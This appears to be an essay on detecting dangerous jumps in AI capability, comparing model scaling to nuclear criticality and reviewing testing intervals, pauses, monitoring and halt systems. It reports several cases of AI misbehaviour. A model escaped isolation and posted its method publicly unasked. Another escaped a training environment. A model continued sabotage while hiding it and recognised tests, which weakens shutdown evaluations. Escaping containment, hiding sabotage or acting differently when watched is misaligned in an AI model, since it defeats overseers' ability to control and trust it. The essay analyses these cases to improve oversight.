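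The model was also less safe during those weeks than later. All the most serious incidents involved early versions, which lacked some of the training that later made the model more reliable. In one test, a researcher's simulated user told the model to escape from an isolated computer and send the researcher a message. It did both, gaining wide internet access on the way. Then, without being asked, it posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. A company can therefore face a new model's risks before the public knows the model exists.

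### Restricted release as a way of slowing the step

Project Glasswing gave defenders access to Mythos Preview nine weeks before the public could use a model of its class, and they fixed some flaws that attackers might otherwise have found first. Anthropic used the same weeks to try out safeguards. The Decoder reports that it deliberately limited the hacking ability of Opus 4.7. Anthropic also released that model with filters that block dangerous requests, to learn how they worked before releasing anything stronger. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic openly acknowledged the gap between the two models.

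Nine weeks is less than half of the five-month lead on the general index, and less than a third of the seven-month lead in hacking. The public therefore still received a model of this class about three months before the old trend would have produced one. The public also got no intermediate versions. Opus 4.7 was close to the old trend, and Anthropic (2026) found that Opus 4.8, released in late May, did not surpass Mythos Preview either. Fable 5 then gave the public a model more capable than Mythos Preview in one step, though its safeguards kept ordinary users from using much of its hacking ability.

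The restricted release, which Mowshowitz calls the closest thing to a pause that AI has had, was a pause in sales. Anthropic kept using the model internally and had a stronger one ready by June. After Slotin's death, new rules at Los Alamos moved people away from the experiments and slowed the approach to criticality. The restricted release was like the first change in that it kept most people away from a model that already existed, but Anthropic had not taken smaller steps to reach that model.

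Restricting access is still worthwhile because it limits how many copies run and who directs them. Later, organizations doing security or biomedical research could apply to use the Mythos models, so Anthropic could widen access gradually and stop if something went wrong. It also helped that the nearest competitors were cautious. OpenAI also restricted GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking abilities, and the best freely downloadable models were well behind. Epoch AI cites estimates that put one of them, GLM 5.2, between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, about four to seven months behind. If anyone had released a model like Mythos Preview for download in April, Anthropic's restrictions would have achieved little.

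Anthropic also made this decision voluntarily, as it states that its safety policy did not require it to withhold the model. It could have released Mythos Preview to everyone on 7 April without breaking its own rules, and most software companies might then have first learned of the jump in capability from an attack.

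## Rules that require testing between steps

Anthropic's rules required it to assess Mythos Preview's risks, but not to withhold the model. Other leading developers have similar rules, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists testing timetables and conditions for halting development among the features they share. The first timetables limited how much a developer could increase effective compute between tests, much as reactor operators limit how far they pull a control rod before they stop and count neutrons. Developers have since moved towards testing at calendar intervals and reviewing models at set stages, but a sudden jump can happen between checks under either approach.

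### The first intervals and their margins

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run. It also promised to test every three months, because fine-tuning can bring out new abilities with little additional compute. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, set the interval at a twofold increase. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set a goal of testing after every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning.

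Anthropic added a safety margin by planning tests that would raise an alarm at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. Suppose the danger begins at 60 units, so the alarm level is 10. In the worst case, a model passes a test at just under 10 units and the next test is due at just under 40. That test raises the alarm, and the developer can still increase effective compute by half before reaching 60. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a rate Anthropic has used as an illustration, the developer has about two months to finish testing and respond.

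Google DeepMind also planned a margin but did not specify its size. Anthropic's sixfold margin was optimistic. In the best of Snell and colleagues' results, fine-tuning revealed an ability at about a quarter of the compute otherwise needed, so even a good test might not have detected it at a sixth.

Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin in October 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of testing was not mature enough to support a precise figure. The company kept the fourfold interval but extended the three-month interval to six months, because frequent testing had left its staff too little time to develop better tests.

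*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post from the time, called the new version weaker and objected that Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due. In the comments, a member of Anthropic's stress-testing team disputed that reading but conceded that the company's tests had significantly underestimated what its models could do. The commenter argued that the models were still far enough from the dangerous thresholds that the error did not matter. That was a reasonable defence in 2024, but it gets weaker as models approach the thresholds.

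### A 500-fold jump with and without stops

A pooled national project might go straight to a model with 500 times the compute of any before it. That jump is about 4.5 fourfold steps (log 500 ÷ log 4). Anthropic's first policy would require tests at 4, 16, 64 and 256 times the old maximum, with about half a step left. OpenAI's first interval would require eight tests on the way, and Google DeepMind's would require three.

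The table assumes a steady 100-day run and tests that take 30 days. In the last column, the developer saves a copy for the testers at each point but keeps training.

| Compute, compared with the largest tested model | Time since the start | Compute used by the time the results arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 19 hours | 154 times |
| 16 times | 3 days | 166 times |
| 64 times | 13 days | 214 times |
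| 256 times | 51 days | 406 times |

The first results would arrive on day 31, after the run had passed three of the four checkpoints. Anthropic's old margin would not help much, because the run would go from four times the old maximum to six times in about ten hours. Ordinary growth would take about two months to do the same.

If testing waited until the end of the run, the first model tested would have used 125 times the compute of the first one that should have been tested. Stopping for a month at each checkpoint would add 120 days and more than double the length of the run. At the earlier estimate of $400 million a day for the hardware, the added time would cost about $48 billion if the chips stood idle.

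### The rules in late 2026

None of these three companies appears to have kept its original compute interval. Anthropic replaced its whole policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, the same day its staff began using Mythos Preview. Google DeepMind's 2025 revisions provide for regular testing of its most powerful models, but not at a fixed multiple of compute.

| Rules | First interval | What now calls for an assessment |
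|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 times the effective compute, or 3 months | A report every 3 to 6 months, and extra analysis of some much more capable or riskier models |
| OpenAI | 2 times the effective compute | A move from research to staff use, or from staff use to release |
| Google DeepMind | 6 times the effective compute, or 3 months of fine-tuning | Regular tests of its strongest models |
| EU code of practice | – | Points that each company chooses during development, release, and at least every 6 months afterwards for its most capable models |

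Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already covered, it must also analyse that model separately. For a model that only its staff use, it has 30 days to do so after determining that the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The policy sets no deadline for making that determination.

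A calendar interval allows larger steps when progress is faster. At Anthropic's illustrative rate of ninefold a year, effective compute triples in six months. If progress were twice as fast, which Anthropic would count as a dramatic acceleration, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year and ninefold in six months. The entire 500-fold run would fit between two reports. A compute interval would require more frequent tests as progress sped up, but it would miss a change that uses little compute, so a developer needs both kinds of interval.

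The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with EU law, comes closest to combining them. It asks developers to define their own trigger points for lighter tests, for example by time, training compute or stage of development. They could therefore choose a fourfold interval or a much wider one. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for its obligations under EU and Californian law. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI reconsiders its risk reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must also revise a report if further training changes what a model can do, or if connecting the model to new systems raises the risk.

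OpenAI has also proposed a checkpoint during training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September, argues that developers should have to document their safeguards before continuing any leading-edge reinforcement learning run. OpenAI would like this documentation to become a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those nuclear operators prepare. But it accepts that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour.

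### A 24-hour review before internal use

Anthropic created a new checkpoint for Mythos Preview, a 24-hour test of whether the model behaved as intended before staff could use it widely as an agent. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) points out that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use. Anthropic had been concerned about long tasks on networked computers, which are difficult to test in a day.

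Running more copies makes up for only part of the lost time. If a fault appears once in 1,000 hours of work, 100 copies working for 24 hours have a 91 percent chance of showing it at least once. But a fault that appears only on the third day of a task will not show up in 24 hours, however many copies are running.

Anthropic normally takes some reassurance from months of use in which previous models, built in similar ways, showed no sign of dangerous hidden goals. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), it gave this argument less weight because Mythos Preview was a bigger advance over its predecessor than earlier releases had been. Anthropic still judged the overall risk very low, though higher than for previous models. It also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, testing and security, and wrote that the same standard of work would not be good enough for more capable models.

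Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude that developers should rely less on a single test before use and more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether to continue. The 24-hour review could not replace weeks of limited use, but it was still worth doing because a fault that appears quickly could have done damage on the first day.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused any development work over safety. It did so because of the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the top level of hacking ability in its own rules.

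OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls that level Critical. If a model reaches the level below, High, OpenAI has to put adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. At Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company would first train and test at a smaller scale to see how the models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. OpenAI did not specify what result would let the large run begin, so outsiders could not judge whether the smaller runs had gone well enough.

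OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Simple detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more computing. The company aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity. In the most serious cases, staff were expected to pause the work if they couldn't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing as the work it monitored, four times what Dean assumed in his forecast.

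A real case tested that procedure a month later, when a research model got out of a restricted training environment on 20 September (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*). The monitoring system detected within 15 minutes that the model had limited internet access, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company stopped the job only after two and a half hours (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

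Detection was therefore quick, and most of the delay came after a person started looking. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent layers of barriers.

### Reviews between stages and a 35-second halt

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, staff use and release. A model can move to the next stage only after a review of both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient. 日本時事新聞 describes the rules in detail.

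During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust training alone to prevent harm. It keeps training off the internet and has teams of its strongest models try to break through the barriers. Letting staff use the model is much riskier, because the model can then reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get round restrictions and how easy its behaviour is to monitor. It also replays records of past coding work to see what the new model would do. Before release it tests more widely, and for the most capable models it brings in outside testers.

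The reviews control movement between stages, but a large change can also happen within a stage. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. OpenAI cites this as an example of why research needs strict controls, since research projects can be larger than anything customers run. The number of copies could therefore jump before the first review.

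For emergencies, OpenAI built a central system that can stop any research job. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives a limit of 35 seconds from the decision to intervene until the model's output stops. The system works even if researchers have not put a stop function in their own programs. If Control Room fails, model output also stops, on the same principle as the Los Alamos assemblies that used gravity to pull the parts away.

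The 35 seconds do not include the time people take to notice a problem and decide what to do. On the September timings, the job would have stopped within about 19 minutes if someone had ordered a halt as soon as a person began checking. Thirty-five seconds could also be too long for a large group of fast agents, since the harmful instruction in the message-board example could reach nearly every copy in less than ten seconds. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

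### What tests can miss

A test at every checkpoint gives warning only if it can distinguish one step from the next. A benchmark can't do that once a model has mastered it, as Mythos Preview had mastered Cybench. Fermi's crew only had to change the recorder's scale when the pen ran off the paper, but AI testers have to write harder problems, which can take months.

METR reported in November 2026 that the AI abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. It rates a model by the length of the tasks the model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. That length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, and the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on new tasks. If that trend continued, testers a year later would need tasks that take about 270 hours each, or nearly seven working weeks.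 Having three people attempt each of 30 such tasks, to provide a human comparison, would take about 12 person-years.

Even a benchmark on which models can still improve has no natural unit. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that scores can rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another. For some abilities, such as making a scientific breakthrough, the first rare success matters more than any later improvement in the success rate, so a small rise in score could be a large step in practice. Developers therefore have good reason to set the intervals between tests in compute or time, which they can measure, and to use the test results to decide whether to continue.

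Some models also recognize tests. According to Verma and Tkeshelashvili, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be under test in about 29 percent of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. It did so more often in the scenarios most relevant to losing control of a model, such as those about resisting shutdown.

A model's average rate of suspicion matters less than which tests it suspects. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of tasks when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects 29 percent of all tests, testers measure 0.71 percent, which is close enough to the true rate. If it suspects 95 percent of the shutdown tests, they measure 0.05 percent on those tests, a twentieth of the true rate.

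How testers set up a scenario can also change the result. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview did not begin sabotage on its own during testing. But when the testers started the model partway through an act of sabotage, it continued about twice as often as earlier models, and in most of those cases it tried to hide what it was doing. Testers who ran only the first kind of test at a checkpoint would have missed this.

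Thorough tests may also take longer than the step they check. Anthropic gives reviewers 30 days to comment on a Risk Report sent for full outside review. It began using Mythos Preview internally 19 days after releasing Opus 4.6, so a review that started the day Opus 4.6 was released could have ended after Mythos Preview was already in use.

Testing also carried risk, as it had in the accidents of 1945 and 1946. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and others reported that agents had left their test environments.

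### Whether voluntary rules hold under competition

Before 2026, Anthropic had committed to pausing if it could not make its models acceptably safe, whatever its competitors did. It withdrew that commitment in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic argues that if one developer stops while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its chance to do useful safety research. It acknowledges that this had not yet happened.

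Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. The first is when it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and its own measures are weaker. Neither condition covers a close race with one careless competitor, which is the situation Anthropic fears most. Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it has not promised to.

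*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, argues that honesty about these limits is better than a promise the company would not keep. It also raises the concern that other developers will use the change to excuse weakening their own commitments, and notes that the new reports still depend largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose.

OpenAI's August pause is evidence against the most pessimistic view. The company had promised to pause at the Critical threshold, and did so at what it called "great cost". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had slowed one of its own models because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic did not pause. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, it pointed to a 186-page risk report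 and argued that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Both companies were heading for stock market listings at the time.

But two weeks is a short pause. Month-long stops at four checkpoints would add four months, roughly the lead that the strongest models had over the best freely downloadable ones earlier in the year. OpenAI also announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, just as its models were reaching the framework's highest thresholds. Axios reports that the company presented this as part of a general tightening. Even so, a company that can revise its own limits when it reaches them is less constrained than a reactor crew following a regulator's rules.

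Laws can make voluntary rules harder to abandon. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking that law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman had called the company's first to reach the High level for hacking. Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026) reports that OpenAI was confident it had complied, and that the case could become the law's first test.

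AI developers now want common rules. Anthropic thinks third parties should decide which companies have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for shared measurements and incident reporting across countries. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. Shared rules would put a company that stops at less of a disadvantage, since its competitors would have to stop too, but a body run by the companies could allow steps that are too large between tests.

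Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed industry-wide limits that use perplexity as a shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity is the exponential of a model's loss. A loss of 2.00 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 7.4 equally likely fragments of text. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each threshold. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests, but it has not settled where the first threshold should be or how a company would pass.

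Perplexity has advantages as a common scale because developers can predict it from much smaller runs, and outsiders could check it if everyone used the same hidden text. But reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's hacking ability while barely changing its perplexity, and running a million copies instead of a thousand does not change perplexity at all.

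## Where the comparison between fission and AI holds and where it fails

OpenAI's plan to use perplexity is an attempt to give AI developers one number to watch, as reactor operators watch k. The nuclear and AI cases compare as follows on this and other points.

| Case | What people bring together | How fast | Threshold known in advance? | Sign below the threshold | Who can read it | Can people undo the step? |
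|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Pile-1, 1942 | Uranium and graphite | Weeks, a layer at a time | Yes, to within a few layers | Neutron count | The crew | Yes, by putting cadmium back |
| Fission weapon | Fissile material | Too fast for anyone to respond | Yes, to its designers | Almost none, by design | Nobody during assembly | No |
| Daghlian and Slotin, 1945–46 | A plutonium core and neutron reflectors | Slowly by hand, then in one slip | Roughly | Neutron count, until the slip | The people in the room | Only after the first surge |
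| Pooled national training run | Chips and power | About 100 days of training | No | Loss, and scores on some tasks | The developer and its chosen testers | Yes, unless someone has stolen or released the model |
| A million copies of one model | Copies and the links between them | As fast as a company can reassign chips | No, though trials could locate some thresholds | Rare incidents and small outbreaks | The developer | The company can stop the copies, but not undo what they did |
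| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | A larger model and new research | In staff use 19 days after its predecessor's release | No | Rare or partial successes by older models | Mostly Anthropic | Anthropic could limit access to it |

In each nuclear case somebody knew at least roughly where the threshold was, and in the AI cases nobody did.

### A single number and a known threshold

Purity, shape and surrounding material affect a chain reaction only through k, and the threshold is k = 1 in every design. AI developers can track losses, test scores and numbers of copies, but they have no single measure like k with a known threshold.

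Even with one agreed measure, the choice of scale can change the shape of a trend, as the philosopher Toby Ord points out in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the usual rating, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

A poor choice of scale can even produce a false threshold. Suppose an AI system fails on 8 percent of its tasks one year, 6 percent the next and 4 percent the year after. The average number of tasks between failures rises from 12.5 to 17 to 25, and its inverse, the failure rate, falls in a straight line that would reach zero two years later. On a graph, this looks like a reactor approaching criticality, but at zero the system would only stop failing on that kind of task. Ord makes a similar point about METR's time horizon, which could become infinite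 while a model still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning. The inverse count is useful in a reactor because physicists know what happens when it reaches zero.

A reactor crew that measures k knows whether the reaction will keep growing if nobody moves the rods. Ord argues that self-improving AI has no equivalent measurement, because the returns to research can rise for a while and then fall, or fall and then rise. Measurements over a limited range are some evidence about what comes next, but they can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion in ability.

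### Material and neutrons as separate quantities

One critic of the comparison objects that the amount of fissile material in a pile determines k, while the number of neutrons can grow without changing k. In the simplest models of self-improving AI, a single quantity, intelligence, both grows and determines how fast it grows. The critic suggests fire as a better comparison, because a fire keeps going only if it is already hot enough.

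The objection matters for warning because reactor operators can hold k at 0.99 and study the neutrons for as long as they like. With a fire, the temperature being measured is also the quantity that crosses the threshold. Let x be the temperature above the surroundings, scaled so that ignition is at 1, and suppose it changes at the rate x(x − 1). The fuel then cools below 1 and heats up above it. Cooling to 0.5 takes 2.2 units of time from 0.9, 4.6 from 0.99, and 6.9 from 0.999. Someone who heated the fuel in small steps would therefore notice it cooling more slowly each time, but someone who put a lit match to cold fuel would get no such sign.

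More detailed models do have a second quantity. In one that Ord discusses, the amount of AI research labour is the compute C multiplied by the efficiency A with which AI uses it, and efficiency grows at the rate

δ · C^λ · A^(1 + λ − β).

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher, λ measures how much extra researchers help when they all work at once, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If λ is larger than β, the exponent of A exceeds 1 and growth keeps accelerating.

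Compute still differs from uranium in this model. Taking enough uranium out of a pile brings k below 1 and the reaction dies away, whereas taking chips away from the AI slows its progress but leaves the exponent unchanged. If λ is 0.5, for example, cutting compute to a quarter halves the speed, which would give people more time but would not take the process back below a threshold.

The objection is weaker for large numbers of copies. In the message-board example, the number of connected copies determines k, while the number that have picked up the harmful instruction grows. A developer can hold the number of connected copies fixed and watch how many pick up the instruction, as in a pile. An ordinary training run, in which the model does not help to improve itself, involves no chain reaction.

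### How close self-improvement comes to a threshold

Davidson gave a simple example of a threshold for self-improvement in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023. One AI researcher works for three months and writes three papers, which make it possible to run two such AIs on the same chips. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two AIs finish it in two months, and progress speeds up. If it takes eight papers, they need four months, and progress slows down. Progress speeds up as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

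Suppose the work keeps growing in the same proportion. In the faster case, each doubling takes two-thirds as long as the one before, so ten doublings take

3 × (1 + 2/3 + (2/3)² + … + (2/3)⁹) ≈ 8.8 months.

In the slower case, the doublings take about 12.6 years. The first sum is the same kind of series that gives the settled neutron count in a reactor, and its total would never exceed nine months, however many doublings there were.

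No real process could fit unlimited doublings into nine months. Ord calls the time it takes to go once round the loop of improvement the "generation time", a term used in nuclear physics and other fields, and thinks this time is very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. If no doubling could take less than a month, ten would take 13 months instead of 8.8. That is still extremely fast, but developers would have at least a month between doublings to run tests.

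Nobody knows whether each doubling of efficiency in AI research takes more or less than twice the work of the one before. Davidson cites an Epoch AI analysis of image recognition in which it took slightly less, but he calls the data very noisy and doubts that they carry over to more general AI. If each doubling took 1.9 times the work of the one before, the second doubling in his example would take 2.85 months. If it took 2.1 times the work, the second doubling would take 3.15 months. Researchers could not reliably tell those apart, although growth would eventually accelerate in the first case and slow in the second.

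### Training takes months, but some improvements do not

AI developers can save and test copies of a model throughout a training run, whereas nobody can check a weapon's assembly partway through. Developers who get no warning from a run have usually chosen not to stop and test, much as the Hanford crew in 1951 did not wait between steps.

Grace describes a chain reaction as much faster than the human actions that assembled it. This description fits an outbreak among a million connected copies of an AI much better than it fits training.

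Long training runs give less protection if progress comes from other sources. Davidson notes that developers often fine-tune a model with less than 1 percent of its original training compute, and that better prompts or supporting software may need no training. In some areas, a single such improvement has raised performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally more than a twentyfold increase would. An afternoon's change to the software around a model could therefore produce a gain larger than the fourfold interval in Anthropic's first policy.

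Training runs could also become shorter. If researchers had found improvements worth a factor of 10,000, they could train for one month instead of three and still get a factor of about 3,300. Most developers in a race would probably accept that trade.

### Slower recovery near a threshold

People who study lakes, climate and epidemics also try to detect thresholds before crossing them, but they usually lack an equation as reliable as the reactor's. They mainly look for critical slowing down. Near many kinds of threshold, a system takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) explain in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* that recovery time is the inverse of the rate at which a disturbance dies away, so it grows without limit as that rate approaches zero.

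A subcritical reactor behaves this way. If something disturbs the neutron count, the disturbance shrinks by a factor of k in each generation. Now suppose that random disturbances with variance σ² arrive in every generation. The variance V of the count settles where k²V + σ² = V, which gives

V = σ²/(1 − k²).

The variance is about 5σ² at k = 0.9 and 50σ² at k = 0.99. The correlation between one generation's count and the next, called the lag-1 autocorrelation, equals k. Ecologists look for increases in both variance and autocorrelation in records of fish stocks or tree cover, where nobody can measure k directly.

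Early warning signals need time to develop. Pavithran and Sujith (2021), in *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals for critical transitions*, experimented with a metre-long tube containing an electrically heated wire mesh. When they raised the heater power in steps and waited after each one, the air in the tube stayed quiet up to about 600 watts and then abruptly began to oscillate strongly. They then raised the voltage continuously at different speeds. Autocorrelation still rose well before the oscillations began, but the warning was shorter when the voltage rose faster. They concluded that at very high speeds the warning might be too short for anyone to act. Variance rose only at about the time the oscillations began, so it gave almost no warning.

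Faster increases also delayed the oscillations themselves. At 120 millivolts a second, the tube stayed quiet until the power was about 470 watts past the threshold. At still faster rates, the oscillations began only after the power had stopped rising. Anyone who checked the tube right after such an increase would have found it quiet, although it was already unstable. A short test after an AI scale-up, such as Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, could mislead people in a similar way.

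Taking more measurements does not always make a tipping point easier to anticipate. Van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer (2021), in *No warning for slow transitions*, simulated systems such as overharvested populations and polluted lakes as they approached a tipping point. The warning signals were harder to detect when conditions changed quickly, even when the fast and slow simulations had the same number of measurements. The speed of the change matters relative to how fast the system responds. Measuring the ocean's temperature every millisecond, for example, reveals nothing extra, because the ocean does not respond that fast.

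AI developers can save more copies of a model during training to see how its test scores change, but this won't show them how criminals, customers and security teams will respond to it. Those responses may take months, so a developer that releases a new model every two months may release each one before seeing the full effects of the last.

### When warning signals are late, absent or false

Some systems that could adapt to a gradual change fail when the same change happens too quickly, which researchers call rate-induced tipping. In the standard model studied in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (2015), variance and autocorrelation rise only some time after the change is at its fastest. A large random shock can also push a system over a threshold without the system first becoming slower to recover from small disturbances.

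Epidemics come closest to fission mathematically. R, the average number of people each case infects, has a threshold at 1, as k does. *Performance of early warning signals for disease re-emergence*, a case study using COVID-19 data, notes that the expected warning signals may be distorted or absent unless R approaches 1 slowly. Under some conditions, they may appear only long after the disease has started spreading again.

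Early warning signals can also be false alarms. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show the signals but never change abruptly. Even lakes, a standard example in this field, have proved difficult, as the title of *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* indicates. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes caution that even a genuine signal shows only that a system is becoming less stable, not when it will change or by how much.

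The theory of critical slowing down applies poorly to AI ability itself. It assumes a system that stays near a resting state and returns there after a disturbance, but developers intend each generation of models to surpass the last, so there is no reason to expect benchmark scores to show critical slowing down before a dangerous ability appears.

The comparison applies better to the people and organizations that have to cope with AI. Suppose security teams need three weeks to clear the backlog of software flaws after one model's release and seven weeks after the next. The longer recovery would be a sign of strain that could not be found by testing the model. A government could collect these figures without access to any company's models, although it would need data from several releases to establish a trend.

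### Large steps and high speed

A sudden jump and fast, steady progress can both leave people unprepared, but in different ways. Suppose defenders trail attackers by a gap measured in points. Each month, defenders close 20 percent of the gap and better AI adds 1 point to it, so next month's gap is 0.8 times this month's, plus 1. The same equation describes a reactor at k = 0.8 with a source of one neutron per generation, and the gap settles at 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5 points. Suppose also that serious harm begins when the gap exceeds 9 points.

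| Month | Gap after a single jump of 6 extra points | Gap if progress becomes twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 11.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 9.8 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 8.8 | 7.4 |
| 6 | 7.0 | 8.7 |
| 12 | 5.5 | 9.7 |
| Long run | 5.0 | 10.0 |

The jump puts defenders in danger without warning, but they are out of it by the third month. If the speed doubles instead, the gap grows but stays below 9 for seven months. After that, it stays above 9 unless defenders learn to adapt faster or progress slows.

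Davidson mainly worries about speed. In his talk, he considers an AI that can do all the research at a company like Anthropic, and thinks it might make software progress ten times as fast. Better training algorithms had been multiplying effective compute by about 2.5 a year, so ten years' progress in one year would multiply it by about 10,000. He compares this to going from GPT-2 almost to GPT-4 in a year. New dangerous abilities could appear during that year, just as existing methods of controlling AI stopped working.

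None of this requires a sudden jump. It resembles the shrinking doubling times that Christiano described to Yudkowsky more than a pile that changes overnight. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post on Davidson's earlier report compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. The report's central forecast was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them.

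Keeping up with checkpoint tests would become much harder. At the old rate, better algorithms alone took about 18 months to raise effective compute fourfold. At ten times that rate, they would take about eight weeks, less than the 60 days allowed in the earlier examples (30 for testing and 30 for outside comment).

Davidson proposes that developers pause if they see either of two warning signs before they have protections such as outside oversight and strong security. The first, meant for gradual acceleration, is that AI has doubled the pace of software progress, so that three years' worth at the 2020–2023 rate takes less than 18 months. The second, meant for a sudden change, is a model that can do a wide range of difficult AI research tasks by itself.

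The second sign is essential because the first could come too late. If progress suddenly became ten times faster, three years' worth at the old pace would take less than four months. The first sign could also give a false alarm if a single jump looked like lasting acceleration, as Mythos Preview's did at first.

Ord argues that if AI speeds up AI research, each release could bring a larger jump in ability, and society would lose the chance to learn from the harm done by models of intermediate power. He makes this argument only about self-improving AI, but it applies equally to a very large training run after a pause. In both cases, testers inside the company might still see intermediate versions, but everyone else would miss the problems that appear only when many people use a model.

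A developer could keep the steps small by releasing models more often. But if it progressed ten times as fast, it would have to release models ten times as often, and the public would have a tenth as long to learn from each one. Smaller steps help only if people also have time to respond between them. Ord suggests that governments could require leading developers to report their generation times, which would at least show how quickly the steps were coming.

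### Whether institutions slow the effects

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how fast society is transformed will be limited more by how fast people and organizations change than by the abilities themselves. In April 2025, two of them had compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. If most of a new model's effects arrive this slowly, people will have time to observe them even after a large jump in ability.

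Like the argument that customers would make a launch of many copies gradual, this argument is weak when a developer uses its own model for research. It is also weak when a criminal uses a hacking model, because the criminal doesn't need approval from an institution such as a hospital.

Slow institutions can also make a jump more dangerous, because defence depends on them too. In the example of attackers and defenders, if defenders closed only 10 percent of the gap each month instead of 20, the gap would settle at 10 points even with no jump and no acceleration. Kapoor and colleagues would probably agree, since they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want institutions to reform. If defenders closed 40 percent each month, the gap would settle at 5 points even with progress twice as fast. But the first month after a jump of 6 points would still be dangerous. Even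 if defenders had made this improvement beforehand, the gap would rise from 2.5 to 8.5 points.

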